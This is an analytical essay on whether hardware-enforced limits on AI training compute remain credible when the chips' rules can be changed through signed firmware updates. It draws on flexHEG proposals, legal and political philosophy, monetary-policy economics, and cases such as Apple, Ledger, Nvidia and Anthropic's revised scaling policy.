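# Whether a Hardware-Enforced Commitment Stays Credible if Its Rules Can Be Updated

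## How hardware enforces a commitment and how its rules are updated

A hardware-enforced commitment is a promise about how computing power will be used that the chips help enforce. A company or government that wants to limit its work on artificial intelligence (AI) can build the limit into its AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run AI models, so that they will not carry out forbidden computations. The idea comes from compute governance, a branch of AI policy that works through hardware because frontier AI needs a great many chips and only a few firms can make them. Nearly all the detailed designs include a way to change the rules once the chips are in use, since the technology moves quickly and the people who write rules make mistakes. People disagree about how this affects the promise's credibility. A rival may reasonably doubt a limit that someone can change later.

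Suppose state A promises its rival, state B, that no AI chip in its data centers will take part in a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the total used to train a model is a rough proxy for the model's capability. Some years later, A's laboratories conclude that a run of 10^27 FLOP would put them well ahead. B wants to know today whether A will still keep to the limit then.

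The committed party is the company or state whose conduct the rule is meant to limit, here State A. A commitment is an arrangement made now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive, so that others can rely on it. It is credible to the extent that others have reason to expect the committed party to keep it even when breaking it would benefit that party. An update channel is any authorized way to change the rules on a chip after its deployment, and a key holder is a person or body whose cryptographic signature counts toward authorizing an update. The commitment's credibility depends a good deal on whether A is a key holder for its own chips.

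### What the chip adds to a written promise

If A only signs a treaty, B has to check whether A is complying and respond if it is not. Checking is hard because training happens in guarded buildings, and an inspector who sees enough to count the operations may also see how A builds its models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a main obstacle to agreements between major states, because none of them wants to restrain its own AI industry without assurance about the others, and the openness needed for that assurance could leak secrets and speed up the race.

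The proposed design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes in or out. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys inside and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor can certify a narrow claim, such as "this model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train", without revealing anything else. The whole design would be open source so that B's engineers could look for back doors.

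Counting the operations takes care because a large training run is spread over thousands of chips, and each guarantee processor monitors only part of it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sketches a way to do it. Each processor logs the work of its own AI chip, attaches the log to any data the chip sends out, and merges in the logs that arrive with incoming data. Every intermediate result then comes with a record of all the computation that could have contributed to it. The log has to list each chip's operations separately, since a single running total would count some work twice. For example, if one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back, the first chip's processor would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the next step would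 take the true count past 10^26, the guarantee processor blocks it.

A could evade the limit by stopping just short of it, saving the partly trained model, and feeding it back in as though it were new data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the device require an auditor's explanation for large amounts of outside data, or else delay the data's use. They estimate that with a limit of 10^26 and a delay of three months, A would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27. Even a chip that works as intended therefore slows this kind of cheating but does not rule it out.

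The same device can also report what A's chips have done without being able to block anything, leaving B to decide the consequences. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the companion report on treaties, distinguishes verification-based agreements, which rely on such reports, from ruleset-based ones, in which the chips block violations. Reports about past use only require that tampering leave traces, but enforcing a promise about future use requires an enclosure that makes the chip useless before an intruder gets control, because A might one day stop caring whether B notices tampering.

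The treaty report concludes that reporting would probably be more stable than blocking, so long as it deals with the underlying danger. The advantage of a blocking ruleset is that A cannot leave the agreement overnight. But if A has secretly learned to defeat the enclosures, B's own chips are still bound when B finds out, and A's lead grows while B works out how to free them. Under a reporting agreement, B can respond at once. Neither kind of agreement can bind a state with its own chip industry forever, because the state can go back to making chips without guarantee processors, though that takes time and gives others a chance to react.

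The rule can also come from the chips' owner instead of an outside authority. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which the owner places its chips under a rule for a fixed period, cannot lift the rule early, and can prove this to others. A could bind its chips for two years on condition that B does the same. Both could promise to renew well before the two years end, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning.

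### How an update reaches the chip

Phones and laptops already have a version of the update channel. The manufacturer writes new firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, and signs it with a private key that it keeps secret. The device holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one, and installs only firmware that passes the check. FlexHEG uses the same procedure, and the main difference is who signs the firmware.

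Suppose A wants its limit raised from 10^26 to 10^27. Someone writes firmware containing the new limit, and each key holder who approves the update signs the firmware's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one digit of the code does. The guarantee processor stores a number, k, and a list of the key holders' public keys, which the makers load during assembly. When it receives the update, it computes the hash itself and checks the signatures against it one at a time, skipping any from a signer who is not on the list or has already been counted. It accepts the update once it has k valid signatures. This rule is called k-of-n approval, where n is the number of key holders on the list.

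Suppose five states, A, B, C, D and E, hold keys, and an update needs valid signatures from k = 3 of them. A submits its firmware with its own signature twice, a signature from C, and one from a sixth state that is not on the list. Only A and C count, once each, so the old limit stands. A then adds a signature that B gave last year for a security patch, but it fails the check because B signed a different hash. When D agrees to sign, the count reaches three, and the limit on A's chips rises to 10^27 although B never consented.

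Ten trios of key holders could have done this. A belongs to six of them, and three of those six leave B out. A therefore cannot pass an update alone, and B cannot block one alone because blocking takes three refusals. The basic arrangement in the treaty report is stricter. It requires all of a small set of approvers, probably major states, to sign, which gives each a veto. Petrie and Aarne would also allow different thresholds for different changes, with a supermajority for new firmware and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a preset range. An update may even change the list of key holders or the value of k.

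A firmware signature remains valid after newer versions are released. Suppose that version 6, which A's chips ran before the promise, had no limit, and that version 7 introduced the limit of 10^26. Without further protection, A could reinstall version 6 and escape the limit without anyone's approval. Rollback protection prevents this by having the device keep a version number in secure memory and refuse to run firmware with a lower one.

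B needs to know which version A's chips are running. Attestation is a device's signed statement of which firmware and rules it is running. The device signs with a private key that never leaves the enclosure, so A cannot forge the statement without breaking into the enclosure. Attestation also needs rollback protection. Without it, A could install version 7, let its chips attest to it, and then go back to version 6. Attestation covers only the chips that respond, so A might say that some of its chips were lost in transit when they are running in a secret data center.

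### Why some updates have to be compulsory

The simplest way to distribute an update is to publish it and let chip owners install it when they like. Petrie and Aarne point out that this is good enough if the device only attests. Each attestation identifies the rules it refers to. If A declines to install version 8, its chips keep attesting to version 7, so B can see that A has not updated and decide what to make of it.

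Voluntary updating is not enough for enforcement, because an owner who dislikes a new rule can choose not to install it. If an update raised A's limit to 10^27, A would install it within the hour, but A might never install one that lowered the limit to 10^25. In practice, voluntary updating therefore works as a ratchet, an update rule that permits changes in only one direction, here towards fewer restrictions. The treaty report also describes a state that quietly delays installing a new restriction until the others have installed it. Rollback protection prevents the others from going back, so for a while only the delaying state can do what the new rule forbids.

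B has a stake in compulsory updates even though it asked only for the limit to stay where it was. If an engineer finds a flaw in the operation counter that lets large runs get past the limit, A's chips won't stop those runs until A installs the repair, and A has little reason to hurry.

The usual solution is a licence that expires. The AI chip runs only while its guarantee processor holds a current licence, and each licence states a minimum firmware version. When the licence runs out, A has to obtain a new one, and if the new one requires version 8, a chip with version 7 stops working until A updates it. The arrangement needs no internet connection, because A's staff can carry licences into the building by any means they like. It relies on expiry instead of a stop command because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the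 command. An owner who blocks a renewal loses the use of the chip once the current licence expires.

With three-month licences, A can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce this delay, but very short ones burden data center operators. The device also needs a trustworthy way to tell time. If it counts processor cycles instead of using a secure clock, A can leave chips idle, save up their allowance and use it later under the old rules. The treaty report puts the expiry date in the firmware itself and lets a majority of the approvers extend the current version when they cannot all agree on the next one.

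### Two promises in one channel

An update channel puts two promises at risk: that nobody will loosen the limit, and that nobody will tighten the rules or abuse them. B worries about the first, because A could raise the limit to 10^27 with enough help from other key holders. The owner of the chips, whether A's government or a company in A, worries about the second. The treaty report gives the example of a controlling group of key holders that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. Compulsory licences add to the owner's worry, because a licence that covers all use of a chip amounts to a remote off switch.

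Raising k from 3 to 4 helps with both worries, because a fourth signature is then needed to tighten the limit as well as to loosen it. But if licences expire and renewing them also takes three of the five signatures, three key holders can shut down every AI chip in A by doing nothing until the current licences lapse. Requiring fewer signatures for renewal protects A from this, though it also makes it easier for a minority to keep old rules in force after the others have agreed on new ones.

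David "davidad" Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEG and co-wrote the overview, wanted from the start to have rules that would limit all later rules, so that no update could, for instance, make the chips report on their owners. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible in early versions, since it requires a formal language in which to define something like a back door, and a bottom layer of code that is right the first time because nobody can correct it later. They add that the people with power over the rules might not choose to limit themselves even if they could. Some of the protection might come from a minimum amount of permitted computation that no update could take away.

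### What exists in late 2026

Several of the parts were already in commercial use when the flexHEG reports came out in 2025, including rollback protection, attestation and chips that check signatures on their firmware. Attestation was a feature of confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a processor works on it. But the manufacturer alone signs the firmware on these commercial chips, which is 1-of-1 approval. B would be trusting a single company and any government that can give it orders.

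FlexHEG as a whole is a proposal. Petrie and Aarne set out a research program costing between $10 million and $100 million and hoped for deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centers planned for the second half of the decade. Their own estimates suggest this was ambitious. Building the guarantee processor into new chips and waiting for those chips to replace older ones in frontier work would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer began. If work started in April 2025, it would finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033. This is one reason they favor components that third parties could add to existing machines, such as a modified network card.

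The measures that companies and legislators are actually putting in place concern the location of chips. On November 30, 2026, the chip designer Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States (younger cloud companies that rent out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software to combat smuggling, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 processors and infers their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no starting date, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research center CSET that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That may be accurate enough to detect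 a chip in the wrong country, but a chip's location doesn't show how large a model it is helping to train.

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, has a similar aim. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require exported AI chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would count. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement them (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker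 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026).

The Act was not yet law on December 4, 2026. The day before, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act looks likely to pass, although Nvidia's lobbying helped remove a similar export measure from the previous year's bill. Even if the Act passes, A's promise to B would also need a limit on computation, enclosures that B trusts, and an agreement about who may sign updates.

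People disagree about this last item. Critics of updatable designs hold that a rule someone can change later binds no one, because whoever can change it will do so just when keeping the promise becomes burdensome. Defenders reply that if a change needs other parties' signatures, takes effect only after a delay or leaves a public record, breaking the promise is difficult or damaging enough that a rival can still rely on it. Others go further and argue that a rule nobody can change may be less believable, since its owner cannot repair or adapt it and may end up abandoning the chips that carry it.

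## The argument that a rule its holder can change binds no one

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the critics' argument about governments in *Leviathan* (1651). He argues in chapter 26, *Of Civil Laws*, that a sovereign, the person or assembly with the final power to make a country's laws, does not have to obey them. The sovereign can repeal any law that troubles it, so it can be free of the law whenever it likes, and Hobbes infers that it was free all along. He also gives the more general reason that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound."

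That reason comes from the way promises work. If A promises B to stay under a limit, only B can release A, and this gives the promise much of its value. If A makes the promise to itself, A can release itself whenever it wants. This is a serious flaw for B, which wants to know whether the limit on A's chips will hold. Hobbes did not consider it a flaw in government, because he believed that a country needs someone whom the law does not restrain.

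### The argument applied to a chip

Suppose that A's chips refuse to take part in any training run of more than 10^26 FLOP, as A promised, and that a ministry in A holds the only key whose signature the chips accept. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A rule binds a party only if that party cannot release itself from the rule whenever it wants to.
2. Anyone who can change a rule whenever they want to can release themselves from it, by changing it.
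3. Whoever holds the update key for A's chips can change the limit whenever they want to.
4. A holds the key.
5. So the limit does not bind A.
6. The chips give B a reason to rely on the limit only if the limit binds A at the times when A would gain by exceeding it.
7. So the chips give B no reason to rely on the limit beyond whatever A's word was worth already.

A rule that A can change seems not to constrain A, whatever A wants. If A's leaders are content with runs of 10^26, the chips block nothing they are trying to do. If they come to want a run of 10^27, the ministry signs an update that raises the limit and the run goes ahead. Either way, A does what it would have done with ordinary chips, and the enclosures, the second processor and the operation counter would only be an expensive way to record A's current intentions.

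Hobbes rules out one reply A might make, that the limit has become a settled fact after years in place. In the same chapter, he argues that when a new ruler leaves old laws standing, their real legislator is the one "by whose authority they now continue to be laws". On this view, the limit's author is whoever could change it now and chooses not to, regardless of who wrote it or how solemnly.

A's promise to B still binds A, even if A can change the chips' rules. A made the promise to B rather than to itself, and B has not waived it, so A would wrong B by signing the update. The critics are questioning what the hardware adds to that promise. B already had the promise and wanted the chips because it was unsure that A would keep it.

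### When an update can change who approves updates

Taking the sole key away from A and requiring other signatures, a waiting period or a public record would not fully solve the problem, because these protections are mostly firmware, which an update can replace. In the design by Petrie and Aarne, an update can change even the list of key holders and the value of k. Allowing such changes is sensible, since states merge and key holders lose keys, but it gives A a way around the protections.

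Suppose that states A, B, C, D and E each hold a key, and that the chips require four signatures to raise the limit but only three to replace a key holder, because the designers considered replacements routine. A persuades C and D to sign an update that replaces B and E with two agencies, F and G, which take orders from A. A now controls three of the five keys. It can use them to replace C and D too, which gives it all five signatures and lets it set the limit at any level. A needed only two other states to sign one update, which did not change the limit, whereas the designers believed that changing the limit would take the agreement of four states.

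The designers could require four signatures for replacements too. The firmware would also hold that number, so they would have to decide how many signatures it takes to change it, then how many it takes to change that second number, and so on. Critics are referring to this regress when they call every protection updatable.

The regress ends because a chip has a finite number of rules. One can trace every series of updates that the chip would accept and find the smallest group of key holders able to raise the limit. B's actual protection depends on the size and membership of that group, however many signatures the firmware requires to change the limit directly. Hobbes's argument applies in full if A alone can raise the limit, but it doesn't apply if every route requires B's signature, even though every rule on the chip can be changed.

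To stop the regress by design, the hardware needs some logic that no update can change, such as the rules Dalrymple wanted to limit all later rules. The treaty report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, gives the example of a restriction that future rules must not put particular states at a disadvantage. Diplomats can write that restriction, but it is difficult to turn it into a test that a processor could run on a proposed update. A fixed list of approvers would be much easier to express and would block the maneuver with F and G, but nobody could remove an approver whose key had been stolen.

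### What lawyers made of the same problem

Legal theorists have studied this problem for more than a century, usually in relation to parliaments. A. V. Dicey, whose account of the British constitution became standard in the late nineteenth century, wrote that Parliament has "the right to make or unmake any law whatever". *Parliamentary Sovereignty and Written Constitutions in Comparative Perspective* (2023), which quotes the passage, lists among its consequences that no Parliament can bind its successors. If Parliament passed an act with a clause forbidding its repeal, the next Parliament could repeal both. Ekins, in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom*, describes this inability to bind successors as the one exception to Parliament's freedom to enact what it chooses.

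Dicey's exception is strange, because a body that can make any law ought to be able to make one that binds its successors. Suber's *Self-Application* sets out a distinction that H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, drew between two meanings of unlimited power. Continuing omnipotence is the power to make any law at every moment, so it cannot include the power to reduce itself. Self-embracing omnipotence covers every subject including itself, so its holder can give it away permanently. Dicey's Parliament has continuing omnipotence. Hart thought that which kind a legislature has depends on what its courts and officials accept, and that logic could not settle the question.

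Whether a chip's key holder can give up the power to change its rules depends on the design. Under the flexHEG proposals, a sole key holder has the self-embracing kind of power. A could sign an update that replaces its own key with B's, and rollback protection would stop A from restoring the firmware that listed the old key. A would then have lost the power to change the rules, whereas a Parliament that forbids repeal leaves the next Parliament as free as before. Hobbes's argument therefore holds against A only for as long as A keeps the key.

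The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that a supreme rule of change could not change itself at all. Suppose a chip accepts an update if and only if A, B and C sign it. Those three sign an update under which the chip will accept updates if and only if A, D and E sign them. Ross would set out the justification for the new rule as a deduction: an update is valid if and only if A, B and C sign it; they have signed this one; so it is valid. But under the new rule, signatures from A, B and C do not make an update valid, which contradicts the rule that the deduction started from. A valid deduction from consistent premises cannot contradict them.

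A natural objection is that the old and new rules are never in force at the same time. Ross answered that the new rule gets all its authority from the old one, so the old one has to appear in the reasoning that establishes the new. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, accepts that the contradiction is real but denies that it matters to lawyers. Forty-seven of the fifty American states have used their constitution's amending clause to amend the clause itself, and Suber found no court that had struck down such a change for any reason. Suber holds that law is what people accept as law. A guarantee processor is even less affected by the paradox, since it only counts signatures and loads the code.

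Ross's argument therefore doesn't help the critics, but a dilemma that Suber draws from the debate does. Either a system's highest rule of change can be used to change itself, in which case no protection is final, or it is immutable. Suber thinks that law can tolerate the paradox of self-amendment but not immutability. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* gives an example of a clause written to protect itself: "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended." Legislators change such clauses anyway, and courts usually let them.

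A chip designer can make a rule immutable, which a legislature cannot. Judges can decide that a clause against repeal no longer binds, but no ruling can change a list of keys stored in a processor's read-only memory. The rule then holds for as long as the committed party keeps using those chips. Critics of update channels are therefore asking for something that is technically possible.

### Being able to change a rule and having changed it

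The weakest step in Hobbes's reasoning is his inference that because the sovereign can free itself when it pleases, it was free before. Philosophers who defend the idea of duties to oneself reply that having the power to cancel an obligation is different from having cancelled it. For example, an employee who may resign without notice still has to come to work until they resign.

A British case shows that a repealable rule can constrain its maker until it is repealed. The European Communities Act 1972 gave European law priority over British statutes, including later ones. When part of the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 conflicted with European law, the courts set that part aside in the *Factortame* litigation. Some lawyers took this as the end of Dicey's doctrine, but Head of Legal, a British law blog, argues that the judges were still obeying Parliament, since European law had priority only because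 of the 1972 Act. Parliament could have repealed that Act at any time, and eventually did when Britain left the European Union, but until then the Act limited the effect of Parliament's later statutes.

In the same way, A's chips will block a run of 10^27 FLOP until the ministry signs an update. Until then, a laboratory in A cannot start one by mistake or because its director is impatient. If B receives attestations, A's leaders cannot order one secretly either, because the chips would report the new firmware. A rule its holder can change therefore still binds everyone who does not hold the key, and the key holder must take a deliberate step before breaking it.

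This still does little to reassure B, which worries about the day when A's leaders have thought the matter over and want the larger run, because they will then take the step. Similarly, the employer in the example knows that the employee has to come in this week, but wants to know whether anyone will be at the desk in spring.

I think the critics do better to give up the claim about what binds A and keep the claim about what B can expect.

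If A can change the limit alone, with little effort or penalty, B can learn hardly anything from the chips about what A will do when it would gain by exceeding the limit. This version of the argument needs no theory of obligation, and the distinction between being able to sign and having signed does not answer it.

### When someone else holds the key

The restated argument still depends on A holding the key. In the usual story about self-binding, the committed party does not hold it. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The crew could untie him at any moment, but the ropes hold because the crew have wax in their ears and Ulysses is the one who will want the ropes undone.

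Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, made this story the standard image of rational self-restraint in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves. He largely withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), because a society is not one person and those who write a constitution are often trying to bind somebody else, such as a rival party, a future majority or the next generation.

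This change of view matters for A's chips. If B and C hold the keys, they maintain A's limit with A's original consent, so Hobbes's remark about being bound to oneself does not apply to it. Elster's point also weakens A's promise in one respect. The leaders who accept the limit may be out of office when it begins to hurt, and if their successors inherit the key, those successors can remove a limit they never chose.

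The argument extends to a separate key holder only if the key holder will act as the committed party wishes. Sometimes it will, because the committed party can give it orders or pay it, or because the two want the same thing when the time comes. The economist Bennett McCallum argued similarly that delegating a promise to a central bank merely moves the problem if the government can take the power back. But the existence of an update channel doesn't show that the key holder will act this way. That depends on the particular parties and the relations between them, so critics need evidence in each case.

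### Three companies that held the only key

In February 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the protection on the iPhone of an attacker in the December 2015 San Bernardino shooting. The FBI wanted to try passcodes until one worked, but Apple's existing software slowed repeated guesses and could erase the phone's data after ten wrong ones. The FBI could not replace that software itself, because the phone would run only code that Apple had signed.

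Apple did not want to change the rule, but the protection depended on its signature, so the government tried to compel the company to sign software that would remove the protection. If a company in A holds the key to A's chips, the government that made the commitment can issue such orders, and B would be rash to treat the company as independent of it. Yet Apple refused, and the dispute was public for about six weeks until the government got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on whether the order was lawful. The case shows that a state may try to compel a sole key holder, but not how often it would succeed.

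Ledger, a French company, sells devices that store the secret keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. In 2022 it assured customers that a firmware update could not extract those keys from the device's secure chip. In May 2023 it announced Ledger Recover, a paid service in which new firmware would encrypt a backup of the owner's recovery secret, split it into three parts and send each to a different company. Many customers were furious. Ledger explained that it had always been possible to write firmware that exported keys, and that customers had always relied on the company not to issue it.

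The service was optional, and an owner had to approve the backup on the device. Nobody showed that Ledger had taken a key without consent. But customers learned that they had been wrong about what the device could do. They had mistaken a description of the current firmware for one of the hardware, which was easy to do because the two had matched for years. In response to their anger, Ledger postponed the launch and promised to publish more of its code, but it kept the power to sign new firmware.

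Nvidia faced a similar suspicion about a feature it denied having. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Days later Nvidia published Reber's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in reply, which states that Nvidia's chips contain no remote kill switch and never should. It argues that such a switch would be a single point of failure that attackers could exploit, and that its mere existence would undermine trust in American technology. It cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the US government access through a store of keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the prospect of government access put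 users off.

Reber's denial may be accurate and still leave a Chinese buyer uneasy, because, like Ledger's assurance, it describes the product as it stands. Nvidia signs the firmware for its own chips, so the buyer has to trust the company, and the government that can give it orders, not to sign something different next year. Reber contrasts kill switches with optional software features that the customer controls, such as remote wiping on a phone. Nvidia plans to require its Fleet Intelligence software at many overseas cloud companies, so location tracking will no longer be optional for those customers. This does not contradict the denial, because the software is not a kill switch.

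None of this shows that the H20 had a back door. Reber's objections are also weaker against an open design with several key holders than against a secret switch that one company controls. But they still have some force, because somebody else can turn off a flexHEG chip whose licence has to be renewed.

### A pledge that its author withdrew

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, provides a clear recent example of a party changing its own rule, though no hardware enforced that rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. In it, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that drops the pause pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing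 development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lets the company change the policy without outside approval. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the Board. Anthropic has committed to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice, and it gave none for version 3.0. By July 8, 2026, the policy had reached version 3.4.

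Anthropic's main reason is that the risk from AI depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) gives three further difficulties: tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models. On the last point, it cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible.

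Karnofsky (2026), the employee who led the revision, gives a personal account of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that their models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. The old policy also gave staff an incentive to argue that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have such serious consequences. Karnofsky denies that a sudden rise in risk prompted the change and presents it as correcting a bad design.

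This is close to what the critics would predict. The pledge required little of the company while the thresholds were distant, and the company withdrew it when a long pause began to look likely. A commenter under Karnofsky's post made almost exactly Hobbes's point, objecting that Anthropic had not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". The same commenter reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy did tie the company to a mast.

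The example needs two qualifications. First, the old pledge was never unconditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency. The policy's second version broadened the footnote to cover competitors who were about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic could have invoked this clause and kept the pledge. Williams and Freund think that openly dropping the pledge was more honest, and they had already doubted that the company would ever pause. Second, under the new policy Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it has yet to match.

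The other reason is that the policy changed what Anthropic did, even though the company could rewrite it at any time. Karnofsky credits the policy with protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved, because they needed work from many teams with other priorities. Anthropic activated those protections in May 2025, and version 3.0 keeps them. The company met the requirements it found manageable and rewrote the ones it expected to be ruinous. This suggests that a rule can bind even an author who is free to change it, at least when the temptation to do so is moderate.

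Williams and Freund report that some people now trust the company's commitments less because of the change, and they worry that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own. The risk of losing trust was evidently not enough to make the company keep the pledge.

Building the pledge into Anthropic's chips would have made little difference if the Board had held the only key, because the same vote, followed by a signature, would have removed it. If an outside party had held a second key, Anthropic would have had to convince that party that its reasons were good. A regulator might have agreed that a lone pause would do more harm than good, but a competitor that stood to gain from the pause would have had good reason to refuse.

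## Time inconsistency and whether delegation only moves the problem

Anthropic's leaders may have been sincere about why they withdrew the pause pledge, and a conscientious person could accept their reasons, but that would do little to reassure someone in B's position. Since the 1970s, economists have studied promises that fail without anyone acting in bad faith, mostly government promises to keep inflation low. Their work explains why a party might want to break its own rule. They have also long argued about whether it helps to put someone else in charge of the rule.

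### Why a well-meaning party breaks its own rule

Economists used to find it hard to say why a competent government should commit itself to a rule. Fischer, reviewing the debate in 1988, explains that discretion seemed at least as good as any rule. Discretion means choosing the best action in each period, without being bound by earlier announcements. Officials with discretion could adopt any good policy that a rule would prescribe, and they could still do something else if circumstances changed.

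Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed what was wrong with this reasoning in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. One of their examples is about houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best for the country if nobody built there, but once people have built, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. The government announces that it will never pay. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they expect the government to protect them once they live there. So they build, and the army's engineers build the levees. The government makes a reasonable choice at each stage, but the result is expensive, and a law against building would have prevented it.

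This is a case of time inconsistency, in which the best plan today is no longer the planner's best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Once people have decided where to build, keeping the promise can no longer influence that decision, so the government's best choice changes even though its values are the same and nothing unexpected has happened.

In the general two-period argument, what people do in the first period depends partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. Officials in the second period take those earlier decisions as given and choose the best policy from there. A planner who fixed policy for both periods at the start would also count the later policy's effect on the earlier decisions, because people foresee that policy. The officials' choice therefore matches the planner's only if the later policy doesn't affect what people do earlier, or if that effect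 makes no difference to how well things turn out.

Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, the public gains if anyone may copy it, so a government with full discretion would cancel the patent. Inventors who foresaw this would put less effort into inventing. Kydland and Prescott also suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were holding back investment in new sources because they expected price controls. The prospect of more taxes on "excessive" profits could also discourage new drilling, even though such a tax could not affect wells already drilled.

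The two economists stress that policymakers who behave this way need not be "stupid or evil". They need not be shortsighted either, since the argument holds even if they weigh every future consequence of each decision. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out how surprising it was that the problem arises even in a society of households with identical tastes, and not just under a greedy despot. B therefore cannot settle its doubts by finding out that A's leaders are honest and careful. If B has kept its own training runs small for three years because it trusted A, A's leaders will take those three years as given when they decide what to do next.

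### What it costs to be able to surprise people

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the argument into a model simple enough to work through by hand. Let π be the inflation rate that the policymaker chooses and πe the rate that people expected when they agreed their wages. The policymaker wants to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ½π² − b(π − πe)

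The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation. If prices rise faster than workers and employers expected, real wages fall and firms hire more workers. The real value of the government's debts also falls. The policymaker gains b from each point of surprise inflation. b is positive because the policymaker thinks employment is too low, perhaps because taxes discourage work. Suppose b = 2.

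Under discretion, people form their expectations before the policymaker acts, so the policymaker takes πe as fixed. Raising inflation slightly from a rate of π adds π per unit to the loss through higher inflation and subtracts 2 per unit through surprise. The policymaker therefore chooses π = 2, whatever people expected. People can do this calculation too, so they expect 2. Nobody is surprised, and the loss is ½ × 4 − 2 × 0 = 2.

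Now suppose the policymaker is bound to zero inflation and everyone knows it. Then π and πe are both zero, and so is the loss. Employment is the same as under discretion, because inflation surprises no one in either case, but the country avoids the inflation.

Finally, suppose people believe in the zero rule but the policymaker can break it. With πe = 0, the best choice is again π = 2, and the loss is ½ × 4 − 2 × 2 = −2, so the policymaker gains 2 by breaking the rule.

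| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Binding rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Believed rule, then broken | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The policymaker prefers the last row but cannot count on it, because people who understand the temptation will expect inflation of 2 rather than zero, which leads to the worst of the three outcomes. Being able to break the rule therefore leaves the policymaker with a loss of 2 instead of 0.

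### The same model applied to chips

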